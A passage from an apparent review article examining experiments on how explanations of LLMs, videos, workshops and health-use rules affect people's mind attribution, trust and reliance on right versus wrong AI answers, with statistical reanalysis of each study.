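| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised mind attribution by about half a point, except for bodily capacities such as feeling tired. Some viewers may have repeated what they had heard, because the narrator said that LLMs show empathy and understand people, and the survey asked viewers to answer from their prior experience and what they had just learned in the video. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the five capacities that the video had referred to. Viewers therefore drew some conclusions of their own, though someone told that a program has compassion could easily infer that it has feelings.

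The result for the machine video matters more to anyone hoping to correct the public's views. The video had no detectable effect on mind attribution. People who had just learned that LLMs predict one word after another credited them with about as much of a mind as people who had watched no video.

One reason is that there was little to correct, since an average of 1.62 for the emotional capacities is close to the bottom of the scale. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found something similar in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The median was 6, and 43% chose the lowest rating. A minority gave much higher ratings, which raised the mean to 22. Explaining that chatbots don't have feelings would therefore correct a mistake that most people don't make,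 or make only slightly.

The cognitive ratings had more room to fall, but it isn't obvious that they should have fallen. The list includes doing computations, which LLMs certainly do, and knowing and reasoning, which people can reasonably attribute to a system that answers hard questions well. Learning that it does so by predicting words doesn't have to change that judgment, because someone who thought LLMs reason may now think they reason by predicting words.

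### Less trust in a friend than in a tool

Participants also answered single questions about trust, confidence and their feelings towards LLMs. Agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" averaged 4.31 out of 7 among companion viewers and 4.77 among tool viewers, with the other two groups in between. This does not fit the idea that seeing more of a mind in LLMs makes people trust them more. Chen and colleagues do not report a reliable difference between either video and no video, so the companion video may have lowered trust, the tool video may have raised it, or both.

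The scripts' closing lines may explain this. The tool video ends by saying that it is important to know how to use LLMs "to obtain reliable information", and the companion video ends by saying that it is important to know "when we can trust them". The first line implies that LLMs can be reliable and the second that they sometimes can't be trusted, and viewers then answered survey questions about trust. Some viewers may also have found the talk of friendship off-putting, as people apparently did in *CompanionSim* (2026), where chatbots' claims about their relationship with the user lowered trust ratings.

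The tool and machine videos both made people more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). This makes sense for the tool video, which gives advice on how to do that. The machine video contains almost no such advice, yet it raised confidence more than half as much. Its viewers may have felt more in control because they had some idea of how LLMs work. If so, an explanation could encourage overreliance by raising people's confidence more than their competence.

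The machine video also improved how people felt about LLMs. When asked "Overall, how do you feel about LLMs?", its viewers averaged 4.98 on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), compared with 4.48 for people who watched no video. Judging from the published margins of error, the true difference could be from about 0.15 to 0.85 points.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. The comparison group watched no video, so the explanation of word prediction may have mattered less than spending five minutes with a friendly narrator who treats LLMs as interesting and useful. Comparing the three video groups would separate these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues do not report that people who watched the machine video felt reliably better than those who watched the tool or companion video.

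### Eight questions for an assistant called Theta

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants, again without a background in computer science. They excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week, so the study doesn't cover the people with the most opportunities to rely on a wrong answer. The researchers again randomly assigned each participant one of the three videos or no video. Participants then answered eight factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

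The questions came from an earlier experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Kim and colleagues based 32 questions on children's trivia books and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly without help. Each question had two possible answers, so the pilot group did worse on these 12 than they would have by random guessing.

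Chen and colleagues varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether its explanation was consistent, which gave four types of answer. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. The researchers counted yes as the right answer.

| Theta's answer | Consistent explanation | Self-contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right ("yes") | Divers can explore the remains on guided tours | The government has completely banned diving there, but tour companies offer dives |
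| Wrong ("no") | The water is too deep for recreational divers | The site is inaccessible, but is also a popular diving destination open all year |

Each participant saw two answers of each type. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to put the contradictions in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would probably catch them but someone skimming would miss them. Agreement with these answers therefore partly measures how closely people read.

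Participants chose the same answer as Theta 75% of the time, and the videos made little difference. The figure was 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. Each figure could be off by about five points, so the study rules out large effects on overall agreement but not small ones.

Across all four groups, participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers but only 62% of contradictory ones. The gap was wider among those who watched the video presenting language models as machines, who agreed with 87% and 57%. The other three groups agreed with roughly 64% of contradictory answers on average. Differences this large between groups in how they react to contradictions would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.012).

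People who watched the machine video agreed with Theta as often as everyone else did, but they agreed more often with its consistent answers and less often with its contradictory ones. In the invented example at the start, they resembled Carla, who learned to reject bad answers while still accepting good ones, rather than Ben, who became suspicious of everything.

### Rejecting right answers along with wrong ones

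The resemblance fails if the answers that machine viewers rejected were right, and half of the contradictory answers were. Let *a* be the share of right contradictory answers that people accept and *b* the share of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the proportion of these questions they get correct is

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

Accuracy depends only on discrimination, *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *b* is the share of wrong answers they accept. People who watched the videos presenting language models as machines accepted 57% of contradictory answers on average, but this average doesn't determine their accuracy. If they accepted 64% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, they got 57% of the questions correct. If they accepted 50% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones, they got 43% correct. If they accepted 57%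 of both, they got 50% correct.

Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each video, so nobody can tell from the paper whether the machine video helped. Their appendix does give accuracy for all participants combined. People got 45.1% of questions correct when Theta's explanation was consistent and 44.9% when it was contradictory. Contradictions reduced agreement by 23 points and left accuracy where it was, because people rejected right answers along with the wrong ones. (The main text lists accuracy among the things that consistency influenced, but the test in the appendix shows no such effect, with a *p*-value of 0.90.)

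Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was therefore below the 50% expected from guessing. Their discrimination was about −10 points, meaning they accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

This doesn't show that Theta fooled them. Suppose someone ignores Theta and, like many people in the pilot, holds false beliefs about these topics. If she answers only 40% of the questions correctly, she will agree with Theta on 40% of the questions where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. Her discrimination is −20 points, although Theta had no influence on her. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so they cannot rule this out.

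Outside this experiment, a contradiction is probably a better warning sign. To prepare their materials, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions. They found contradictions in three of the explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. In their experiment, participants who saw a wrong answer were more accurate when its explanation contradicted itself.

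The caution of people who watched the machine video is therefore more useful when contradictory answers are wrong more often. If the video lowers acceptance of contradictory answers by seven percentage points, whether they are right or wrong, and a share *p* of them are wrong, accuracy on those answers changes by 7(2*p* − 1) points. Accuracy stays the same when half are wrong, as in Chen's experiment, and rises by seven points when all are wrong, as in Kim's materials.

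Even then, the overall benefit would be small. Only three of Kim's 24 explanations contained a contradiction, so a seven-point gain on those three would raise accuracy across all 24 by less than one point. Most of the wrong answers were consistent, and the machine video showed no sign of protecting people from consistent answers, since its viewers accepted 87% of them. Chen and colleagues found it hard to get GPT-4o to contradict itself on request and sometimes had to add more specific instructions. In practice, most wrong answers are probably fluent and coherent, and a video that helps people notice contradictions would do little to help them spot those.

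Links to sources worked better in Kim's experiment, which had 308 participants. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it 67% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. When it also linked to relevant websites, they agreed 73% of the time when it was right and 68% when it was wrong. Discrimination, the first percentage minus the second, rose from −11 points to +5, even though people clicked a link only about 28% of the time. The links gave people a way to check the answer in front of them, which a general account of how LLMs work cannot do.

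### Whether the machine video corrected both errors

Chen and colleagues measured feelings in the first study and reliance in the second. The studies were nine months apart and had different participants, so they don't show that any one group became both more positive about LLMs and more careful with the models' answers. A video may well have both effects on the same people, but it could also reassure some people and alert others.

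Feeling positive about LLMs is also different from being unafraid of AI, and the researchers did not ask about any particular harm. People who watched no video already felt slightly positive about LLMs, so there is little reason to think the sample was frightened to begin with.

The participants were also far more educated than American adults in general. About 94% in the first study and 95% in the second had at least a bachelor's degree. People with less education might find the explanation harder to follow, or might learn more from it because less of it is familiar.

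After watching the five-minute machine video, people reacted more strongly to visible contradictions without accepting fewer answers overall. This result is promising, but its cause is unclear. The narrator explains that LLMs choose among probable words, which may make it easier to believe that a paragraph could contradict itself. But the tool video also mentions that LLMs generate text partly at random, and its viewers showed no such change. Another experiment would need to test whether the result holds when contradictions are a sign of error, and report accuracy for each video.

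### Mind attribution, trust and reliance

The results fit poorly with the idea that overreliance and inflated fear both come from seeing a mind in AI. The companion video increased mind attribution, but its viewers trusted LLMs less than viewers of the tool video did and agreed with Theta about as often as everyone else. The machine video improved people's feelings and changed how they treated contradictory answers, but had no detectable effect on mind attribution. Any benefit of the machine video therefore probably doesn't come from persuading people that LLMs have no mind.

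Mind attribution could still have a small effect on reliance. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities higher agreed with Theta more often, while ratings of emotional capacities had no clear link to agreement. They estimated that someone whose cognitive rating was one point higher would agree with Theta about 78% of the time instead of 75%. If the belief causes the agreement, the half-point increase from the companion video should raise agreement by about 1.5 percentage points. The gap between companion viewers and the other groups was almost exactly that large, but a study of this size can't distinguish such a small difference from chance.

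Colombatto and colleagues found a similar split between beliefs about intelligence and beliefs about feelings. Their participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent, with abilities such as memory and reasoning, switched more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for experiences such as happiness and fear switched slightly less often.

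People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious reported more general trust in it (a correlation of 0.25) but did not take more of its advice. The correlation between belief in its consciousness and advice-taking was −0.10, and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular task did correlate with taking it, at 0.58, perhaps partly because people answered the trust question at the end and could remember what they had done.

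These are correlations, and neither team changed people's beliefs about intelligence while holding everything else constant. People may credit a chatbot with intelligence because they already respect its answers. But the pattern suggests that "mind attribution" combines a belief about what the system can do with a belief about what it feels, and that the two relate differently to reliance. Telling the public that a chatbot has no feelings addresses the belief with the weaker link to reliance, and if Colombatto's small negative correlation reflects a real effect, it might lead people to take slightly more advice. Lowering their opinion of its intelligence seems more likely to reduce reliance, but it would reduce reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones.

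Descriptions can also change one judgment about an AI companion without changing another. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) described an AI companion to people as either having or lacking a mind, then had them interact with it. Describing it as having a mind somewhat reduced people's doubts about feeling connected to it, but not their doubts about whether the relationship could enrich their lives.

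So far, the evidence that people's beliefs about a chatbot's emotions are separate from their reliance on its answers comes mainly from questions about trivia and populations, where it hardly matters whether the adviser cares about the person asking. It may matter a great deal when somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner. Both Chen's and Colombatto's teams suggest that beliefs about emotions could have more influence on whether people follow personal advice. A companion video that did not change people's answers to factual questions might still lead a lonely viewer to follow advice she would otherwise have questioned.

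### Beliefs after using the assistant

About half of the participants in Chen's second study rated LLMs' mental capacities before answering the questions with Theta, and the rest did so afterwards. The companion video raised mind attribution, as it had in the first study nine months earlier. But using Theta weakened some of the videos' effects. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already used Theta rated LLMs' cognitive capacities lower than those who had not.

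Colombatto and colleagues found no such drop. People who had received 40 rounds of advice rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 60 out of 100, and people who had not yet received any rated it at 58, a difference that could easily be chance. More than a third of the advice was wrong, but nobody told participants which. Theta's contradictions, by contrast, were visible to anyone who read carefully. The experiments differed in other ways too, but it makes sense that errors lower people's opinion of an AI only when they notice them.

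That could be a problem for any explanation that people watch once. Afterwards they go back to real chatbots, which rarely contradict themselves as openly as Theta did in half its answers, and whose mistakes are much easier to miss.

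## A short text on how ChatGPT works, tested against right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues did not report how often viewers of each video accepted right and wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, reported this for students who read a short explanation of ChatGPT. These students accepted slightly fewer of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions than students who did not read it, but rejected nearly twice as large a share of its right ones. The experiment had only 36 students, so both differences are uncertain.

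The researchers, both at the University of Tartu in Estonia, had some reason to hope the explanation would help. They cite a study in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as clinicians who knew it very well. But people who know about AI differ from others in many ways, so only an experiment can show whether teaching people about AI makes them rely on it less. Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian thesis on the same data, counted the explanation as a success only if students who read it accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions and did not reject significantly more right ones, but it met neither condition.

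### What the students read

In October 2024, final-year students aged 18 or 19 from ten Estonian schools took part online. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or the same introduction followed by a much fuller explanation. Students spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the short version and 4.3 minutes on the long one.

The introduction is entirely favourable. It describes ChatGPT as a popular chatbot that takes account of context, adapts to the user's style, is always available and saves time on routine tasks.

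The fuller text then gives a mechanistic description of ChatGPT, starting with next-word prediction. Readers consider how they would complete "The dog is ___" and see that "furry" or "loyal" is more likely than "bottle". They learn that ChatGPT makes similar judgments because its developers trained it on almost all the public text on the internet. They also learn that it doesn't think or experience the world as people do, and is at its core an extremely large statistical model.

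The text then gives advice on writing prompts, such as providing context and avoiding leading questions, followed by a long list of weaknesses. ChatGPT can misjudge everyday situations, fail at simple mathematics and logic, invent facts and repeat social prejudices. Screenshots show real failures, including one where ChatGPT named the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist. The text warns that ChatGPT sounds confident even when wrong, and that it may explain quantum physics well and then fail an easy logic problem. It ends with a reminder that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking" and three tips: ask the question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere.

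### Eight puzzles and a yes-or-no choice

Everyone then tried eight puzzles from the Math Kangaroo competition, written for pupils about five years younger than they were. Each puzzle has one right answer, and checking a proposed solution takes some effort, as checking ChatGPT's answers often does in real life. Puppart and Aru had given puzzles to GPT-4o and chosen four it solved correctly and four it got wrong in a way that looked convincing at first.

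For each puzzle, students saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and were asked, "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" If they said yes, they moved on. If they said no, they chose from four other answers. The researchers left out ChatGPT's answer so that students had to consider it, rather than say no every time and solve the puzzles alone.

The mistakes in the wrong solutions were fairly obvious. In one puzzle, students had to find the heaviest of several objects using readings from a faulty scale. In its working, ChatGPT gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Across both groups, students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 28% of the right ones. Only two students accepted no wrong suggestions.

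### Fewer acceptances of both right and wrong suggestions

A correct first decision means saying yes to a right suggestion or no to a wrong one. The counts and the last two rows of the table are calculations from the published averages.

| | Short introduction (17 students) | Fuller text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Right suggestions rejected | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
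| Correct first decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Discrimination | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The fall in wrong suggestions accepted was not statistically significant, while the rise in right suggestions rejected was (*p* = 0.025).

Readers of the fuller text resemble Ben, the suspicious user in the invented example. Their signal detection threshold *c* was −0.15, compared with −0.51 for readers of the introduction, so they were less inclined to accept suggestions. Their skill *d′* was also lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.73. These figures are rough because they come from group averages. The higher threshold is better supported than the loss of skill. Puppart and Aru did not test the 10.5-point difference in discrimination, but the spread of the students' scores suggests that it could easily be chance.

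### What the extra caution cost

If the averages are accurate, the fuller text prevented about 7 acceptances for every 100 wrong suggestions and caused about 18 rejections for every 100 right ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often ChatGPT is right. Let *q* be the share of its suggestions that are right. The change in correct first decisions, in percentage points, is

7.2(1 − *q*) − 17.7*q*.

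With half the suggestions right, as in the experiment, the fuller text leads to a loss of about 5 points. If 80% were right and students accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rates, the loss would be almost 13 points. At those rates, the fuller text would help only if ChatGPT were right less than 29% of the time.

The fuller text would do as much good as harm in the experiment only if accepting a wrong answer were about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, it would have to be nearly ten times as bad. That could be true for a question about a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a puzzle about hugs at a meeting.

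Puppart and Aru chose the suggestions so that half were wrong, which gave them enough of each kind without making the test too long. The figure is not GPT-4o's error rate on such puzzles, and newer LLMs solve school puzzles much more reliably. People who use ChatGPT for ordinary work may also meet fewer wrong answers and have more to lose by ignoring right ones. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined real conversations between students and ChatGPT during a quiz. The students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect one in about 4%.

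Accepting every suggestion looks even better when judged by final scores, because it would have got four puzzles right, while students averaged about 3.5. One reason for the lower average is that students who rejected a right suggestion could no longer choose the right answer, because the researchers had removed it. Another is that students who rejected a wrong suggestion usually didn't find the right answer. They found it 22 of 69 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

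Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review by Microsoft researchers, distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. Accepting a wrong answer is always overreliance by the first standard, but by the second it is reasonable if the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would alone. A student who is poor at puzzles and knows that ChatGPT is usually good at them can follow a sensible strategy and still accept several wrong answers.

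Puppart argues in the thesis that students of this age could have spotted the errors without being able to solve the puzzles. That seems right for an error like an object with negative weight. But a student who spots an error knows only to reject that answer, and still has to find the correct one. The fuller text also gave students little help in choosing a strategy, because they learned from it that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple logic but not how often.

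### How much 36 students can show

Puppart and Aru's title says that the text does not reduce overreliance, but the data are too imprecise to show that. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions could be anything from a fall of 27 points, which would cut overreliance by about half, to a rise of 13. The researchers suggest that even a larger study would be unlikely to find a large effect, but their results don't rule one out.

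The published *p*-value for this comparison, 0.236, appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall. A two-sided test, which the study used for correct suggestions that students rejected, gives about 0.47. A study would need roughly 250 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points.

The evidence for an increase in rejected right suggestions is stronger but still fragile. The true increase could be as small as 2 percentage points or as large as 33. Students in one group rejected 28 right suggestions and those in the other rejected 13. If students had accepted three of those 28, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. Two of the four puzzles, one about a hidden lion and one about choosing training days, produced 31 of the 41 rejections, so the result depends heavily on how students reacted to those two.

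The researchers did not test the students' mathematical ability beforehand. In groups this small, chance could easily have put several more good puzzle solvers in one group than the other, which would affect how well each group told right solutions from wrong ones.

They also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the fuller text, but no one for rushing the short one. This removed about a fifth of the people assigned to the fuller text, probably the least patient, but left similar students in the other group. The remaining readers of the fuller text may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison is no longer fully random. It is hard to say which way this pushed the results, because careful students might catch more errors but might also be readier to reject a suggestion and try the puzzle themselves.

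### Why students might reject right answers

Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for why overreliance did not clearly fall. Students may not have learned enough about ChatGPT's limitations, or they may have already known about them. Students who read the fuller text reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not reliably more about its limitations. These self-reports are poor evidence of learning. According to Puppart's thesis, more than half of the students who read only the short introduction said they were better informed about ChatGPT's limitations, although the introduction doesn't mention any.

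Alternatively, people may know more about AI's errors and still think no harder when they use it. Readers of the fuller text spent about as long on each decision as the others (1.56 minutes versus 1.64). Puppart and Aru think people naturally avoid mental effort and that ChatGPT's confident, ready-made answers make this easy. In support, they report that students who spent longer on the wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41).

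But students who spent longer on the right suggestions also tended to reject more of them (a correlation of 0.35). So slower students rejected more suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Perhaps students who already doubted a solution spent longer looking for the mistake. Puppart suggests that the puzzles with right suggestions may have been easy enough for able students to confirm quickly. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that making people slow down would improve their judgment.

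The researchers find it harder to explain why participants rejected more right suggestions. Other studies have found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it afterwards, even when it is right. Puppart and Aru doubt that this happened here, because a general aversion to ChatGPT should also have reduced acceptance of its wrong suggestions. But acceptance of wrong suggestions did fall, by 7 points, and the sample is too small to rule out a fall as large as the 18-point drop for right ones.

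In the thesis, Puppart explains the same results by a rule of thumb, "if you don't know, don't trust". On this view, the text gave students a more suspicious shortcut rather than making them think more carefully. This explanation fits the data at least as well as the paper's. It also makes sense because the students had just read that ChatGPT fails at simple mathematics and logic, and then had to judge its answers to puzzles in those subjects. The text gave them reason to doubt all eight suggestions but didn't help them identify the four that were wrong.

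The procedure may also have contributed, because students could reach the other answers only by saying no to the suggestion. A student who had just read that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking might have said no because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself, not because she thought the suggestion was wrong. The researchers would still have counted this as rejecting a right answer. If she then solved the puzzle correctly, her solution would not have been on the list.

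### Mechanism, warnings and tips in one text

The fuller text combined an explanation of how ChatGPT works with examples of its failures, advice on prompts and tips for checking answers. Any of these could have caused the change, and they could have had opposite effects. The screenshots of failures seem the most likely reason readers became more suspicious, since they are direct evidence that ChatGPT can't be relied on. The explanation of word prediction may have had no effect. To find out, researchers would have to give one group only that explanation and another group only the examples of failures.

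Students could hardly use the tips because they saw fixed screenshots, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT the question again or request a clearer explanation. Puppart notes that learning about LLMs might reduce overreliance indirectly, because people who write better prompts may get fewer wrong answers. This experiment could not detect such a benefit. Longer teaching with practice, or a reminder to verify when people are deciding whether to trust an answer, might also work where a single text does not.

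Puppart and Aru suggest that future texts should also describe ChatGPT's strengths and the kinds of task it does reliably. General praise probably won't be enough, because everyone in the experiment read the favourable introduction first, including the students who later rejected correct suggestions more often.

The researchers did not ask about fear. The students who rejected more right suggestions might have become less worried about AI because they had learned that it is a statistical model that makes silly mistakes, or more worried because they had learned that it confidently misleads people.

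### An earlier text with the opposite result

Morrill and Noetel reported a much more encouraging result in *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023). According to Puppart and Aru, a five-minute text in this earlier experiment reduced both overreliance and underreliance among university students. If so, the readers, like Carla, became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious like Ben. Puppart and Aru describe the experiment in only a few sentences and give no figures, so their account doesn't show how large the improvement was or how strong the evidence is.

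The two experiments conflict less on overreliance than their titles suggest, because Puppart and Aru's results are compatible with a substantial fall in it. They disagree on right advice, which readers rejected less often in Morrill and Noetel's earlier experiment and more often in Puppart and Aru's Estonian one.

One possible reason is that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which Puppart and Aru suggest people may trust differently from LLMs. Puppart's thesis contains a more specific argument, that people judge an AI partly by a general impression of its competence because checking every answer takes too much effort. They are still forming that impression when they meet a simulated system in an experiment, so a text may shape it easily. Most students already have an impression of ChatGPT, and four minutes of reading may be too little to refine it.

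The content of the text may also matter. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), which Puppart and Aru cite, a short text reduced overreliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. Readers can use that warning to decide when to be more careful, if they can recognise such cases. Students in the Estonian experiment learned that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable, which may be true but doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

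The tasks may also explain part of the difference. To catch an error in a Kangaroo puzzle, students had to follow several steps of reasoning and find the faulty one, and few could solve the puzzles that came with wrong suggestions without help. Advice to be critical helps more when people have the knowledge and patience to act on it. The difference may also be due to chance, since a sample of 36 can easily produce a misleading result. A larger experiment could settle this by giving both texts to people using the same LLM on the same questions.

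## Lessons and reminders that teach people when to check

The Estonian students who read a fuller text about ChatGPT rejected more of its right answers without clearly getting better at spotting the wrong ones. A better lesson would teach people when to be suspicious. Researchers have tried this with a workshop in a French school, short health materials in Australia, and a one-sentence reminder attached to an AI's advice. Each produced some sign of selective caution, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

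### Practice in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how LLMs generate text, why the answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why they should not accept an answer just because it reads well. They then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it on an LLM and judged the result, so pupils could compare their prediction with the outcome a minute later. If the answer was poor, they rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

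Two days later, pupils who had attended the workshop and pupils who had not had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with help from a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of these prompts were good, but the other half left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Nobody told the pupils that the prompts differed in quality.

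| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Difference | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils accepted fewer poor prompts than the other pupils (*p* = 0.022), while the small difference on good prompts could easily be chance. This makes them look like Carla, the selective user in the invented example. But these two results don't show that the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones, and when Clerc and colleagues tested that directly, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.228). Workshop pupils also scored higher on *d′*, the measure of skill from signal detection theory (0.53 versus 0.28), but that difference was not significant either (*p* =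 0.150). The workshop may have made pupils more selective, or slightly warier of all prompts written by someone else.

Pupils' ratings of whether the chatbot's answers were correct provide better evidence of selectivity. Workshop pupils distinguished answers to good prompts from answers to poor ones more sharply than other pupils did, and this time the difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.012). But the comparison covers only prompts that pupils had accepted, and workshop pupils had rejected more of the poor ones, so the two groups rated somewhat different sets of answers.

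The bad answers to poor prompts were also relatively easy to catch. A pupil can notice that a reply is generic or skips half the question without knowing any science. A reply that is specific and fluent but false is harder to catch, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources.

Workshop pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often after accepting a poor prompt. Clerc and colleagues' main analysis does not include follow-ups after good prompts, so these pupils may simply have asked more questions about everything. That would matter less than rejecting everything, because a follow-up question takes a few seconds and the pupil keeps the original answer if it turns out to be fine. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-ups after poor prompts scored about 5 points higher out of 20 on their final answers, although more able pupils may be more inclined to ask.

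Practice may also have made mistaken rejections less harmful. Pupils without the workshop who rejected a good prompt and wrote their own scored about 4 points lower than they did on the good prompts they accepted. Workshop pupils who did the same scored no lower. Someone who can write a decent prompt can recover from wrongly rejecting one, whereas the Estonian students had no way to recover after wrongly rejecting ChatGPT's suggestion. These figures rest on very little data, since the 40 pupils without the workshop rejected only about 25 good prompts in total.

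A larger problem is that Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so a class with a better science teacher could have produced some of these results. Their statistics also treat pupils as independent of their classmates, which makes the *p*-values smaller than they should be. The one-point difference in final scores is small enough that an existing difference between classes could explain it.

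The researchers excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the science session and 19 other pupils who did not finish all six problems. The absences are probably less of a problem than they seem, because pupils from the other classes who were away that day are missing too. But workshop pupils had to attend on two days near the end of the school year to be counted, while the others had to attend on only one, so the workshop group may contain a higher proportion of conscientious pupils.

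### Rules about which health questions to ask

Most adults will never attend a workshop, and many can't tell when an AI's answer about their health is incomplete. A rule about which questions to ask an AI is easier for them to use, because they can apply it before they see any answer.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of rules of this kind. The analysis included 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education, a group that most experiments so far have underrepresented. About a third watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, a third looked at seven images with the same content, and the rest saw an infographic about healthy eating.

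The public version of the materials, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, includes a quiz about a relative with gout. People can try asking ChatGPT general questions about the condition, or asking it to put information from a trusted source into simpler words. They should avoid asking which treatment the relative should take, what a particular blood test result means, or what is causing a set of symptoms. The materials give reasons for these rules, including that ChatGPT doesn't have the patient's full history and that doctors often interpret a blood test alongside other information about the patient.

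After seeing the materials, participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about seven situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

| Average intention to ask ChatGPT | Animation | Images | Healthy eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower risk* | | | |
| Learning about a condition | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Learning about its treatment | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| What a blood test measures | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
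| Simplifying reputable information | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| *Higher risk* | | | |
| Advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
| Interpreting a blood test result | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| Whether symptoms call for a doctor | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |

The caution applied mainly to the higher-risk questions. Average intentions for these were 0.70 points lower after the animation than after the healthy eating infographic, and 0.43 points lower after the images. For the lower-risk questions, the three groups hardly differed (*p* = 0.80). The gap between the two kinds of question was 0.77 points among people who had seen the infographic and 1.52 points among those who had seen the animation.

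General trust in ChatGPT was also lower after the animation (2.58 out of 5) than after the infographic (3.17). But people who saw the animation were still just as willing to use ChatGPT for the questions that Ayre and colleagues considered safe. Measuring trust alone might have wrongly suggested that the animation made people suspicious of ChatGPT for every kind of question.

The animation worked better than the images, but this may be because people had to stay on the page for its full length, whereas those who saw the images could move on after a minute.

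The main weakness of the trial is that its test closely resembles its lesson. People learned which questions to "try" and which to "avoid", and straight afterwards they answered on a scale from "definitely avoid" to "definitely try". Many may have been repeating what they had just learned. People need to remember a rule to follow it, but someone who receives a worrying test result on a Friday night, with no doctor available until Monday, may ask ChatGPT anyway. Ayre and colleagues point out that people often don't act on their intentions.

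The trial also ended before ChatGPT gave any answers, so it didn't test whether participants could spot wrong ones. They became better at telling risky questions from safe ones, but someone who follows the rules perfectly can still accept a false statement about what gout is.

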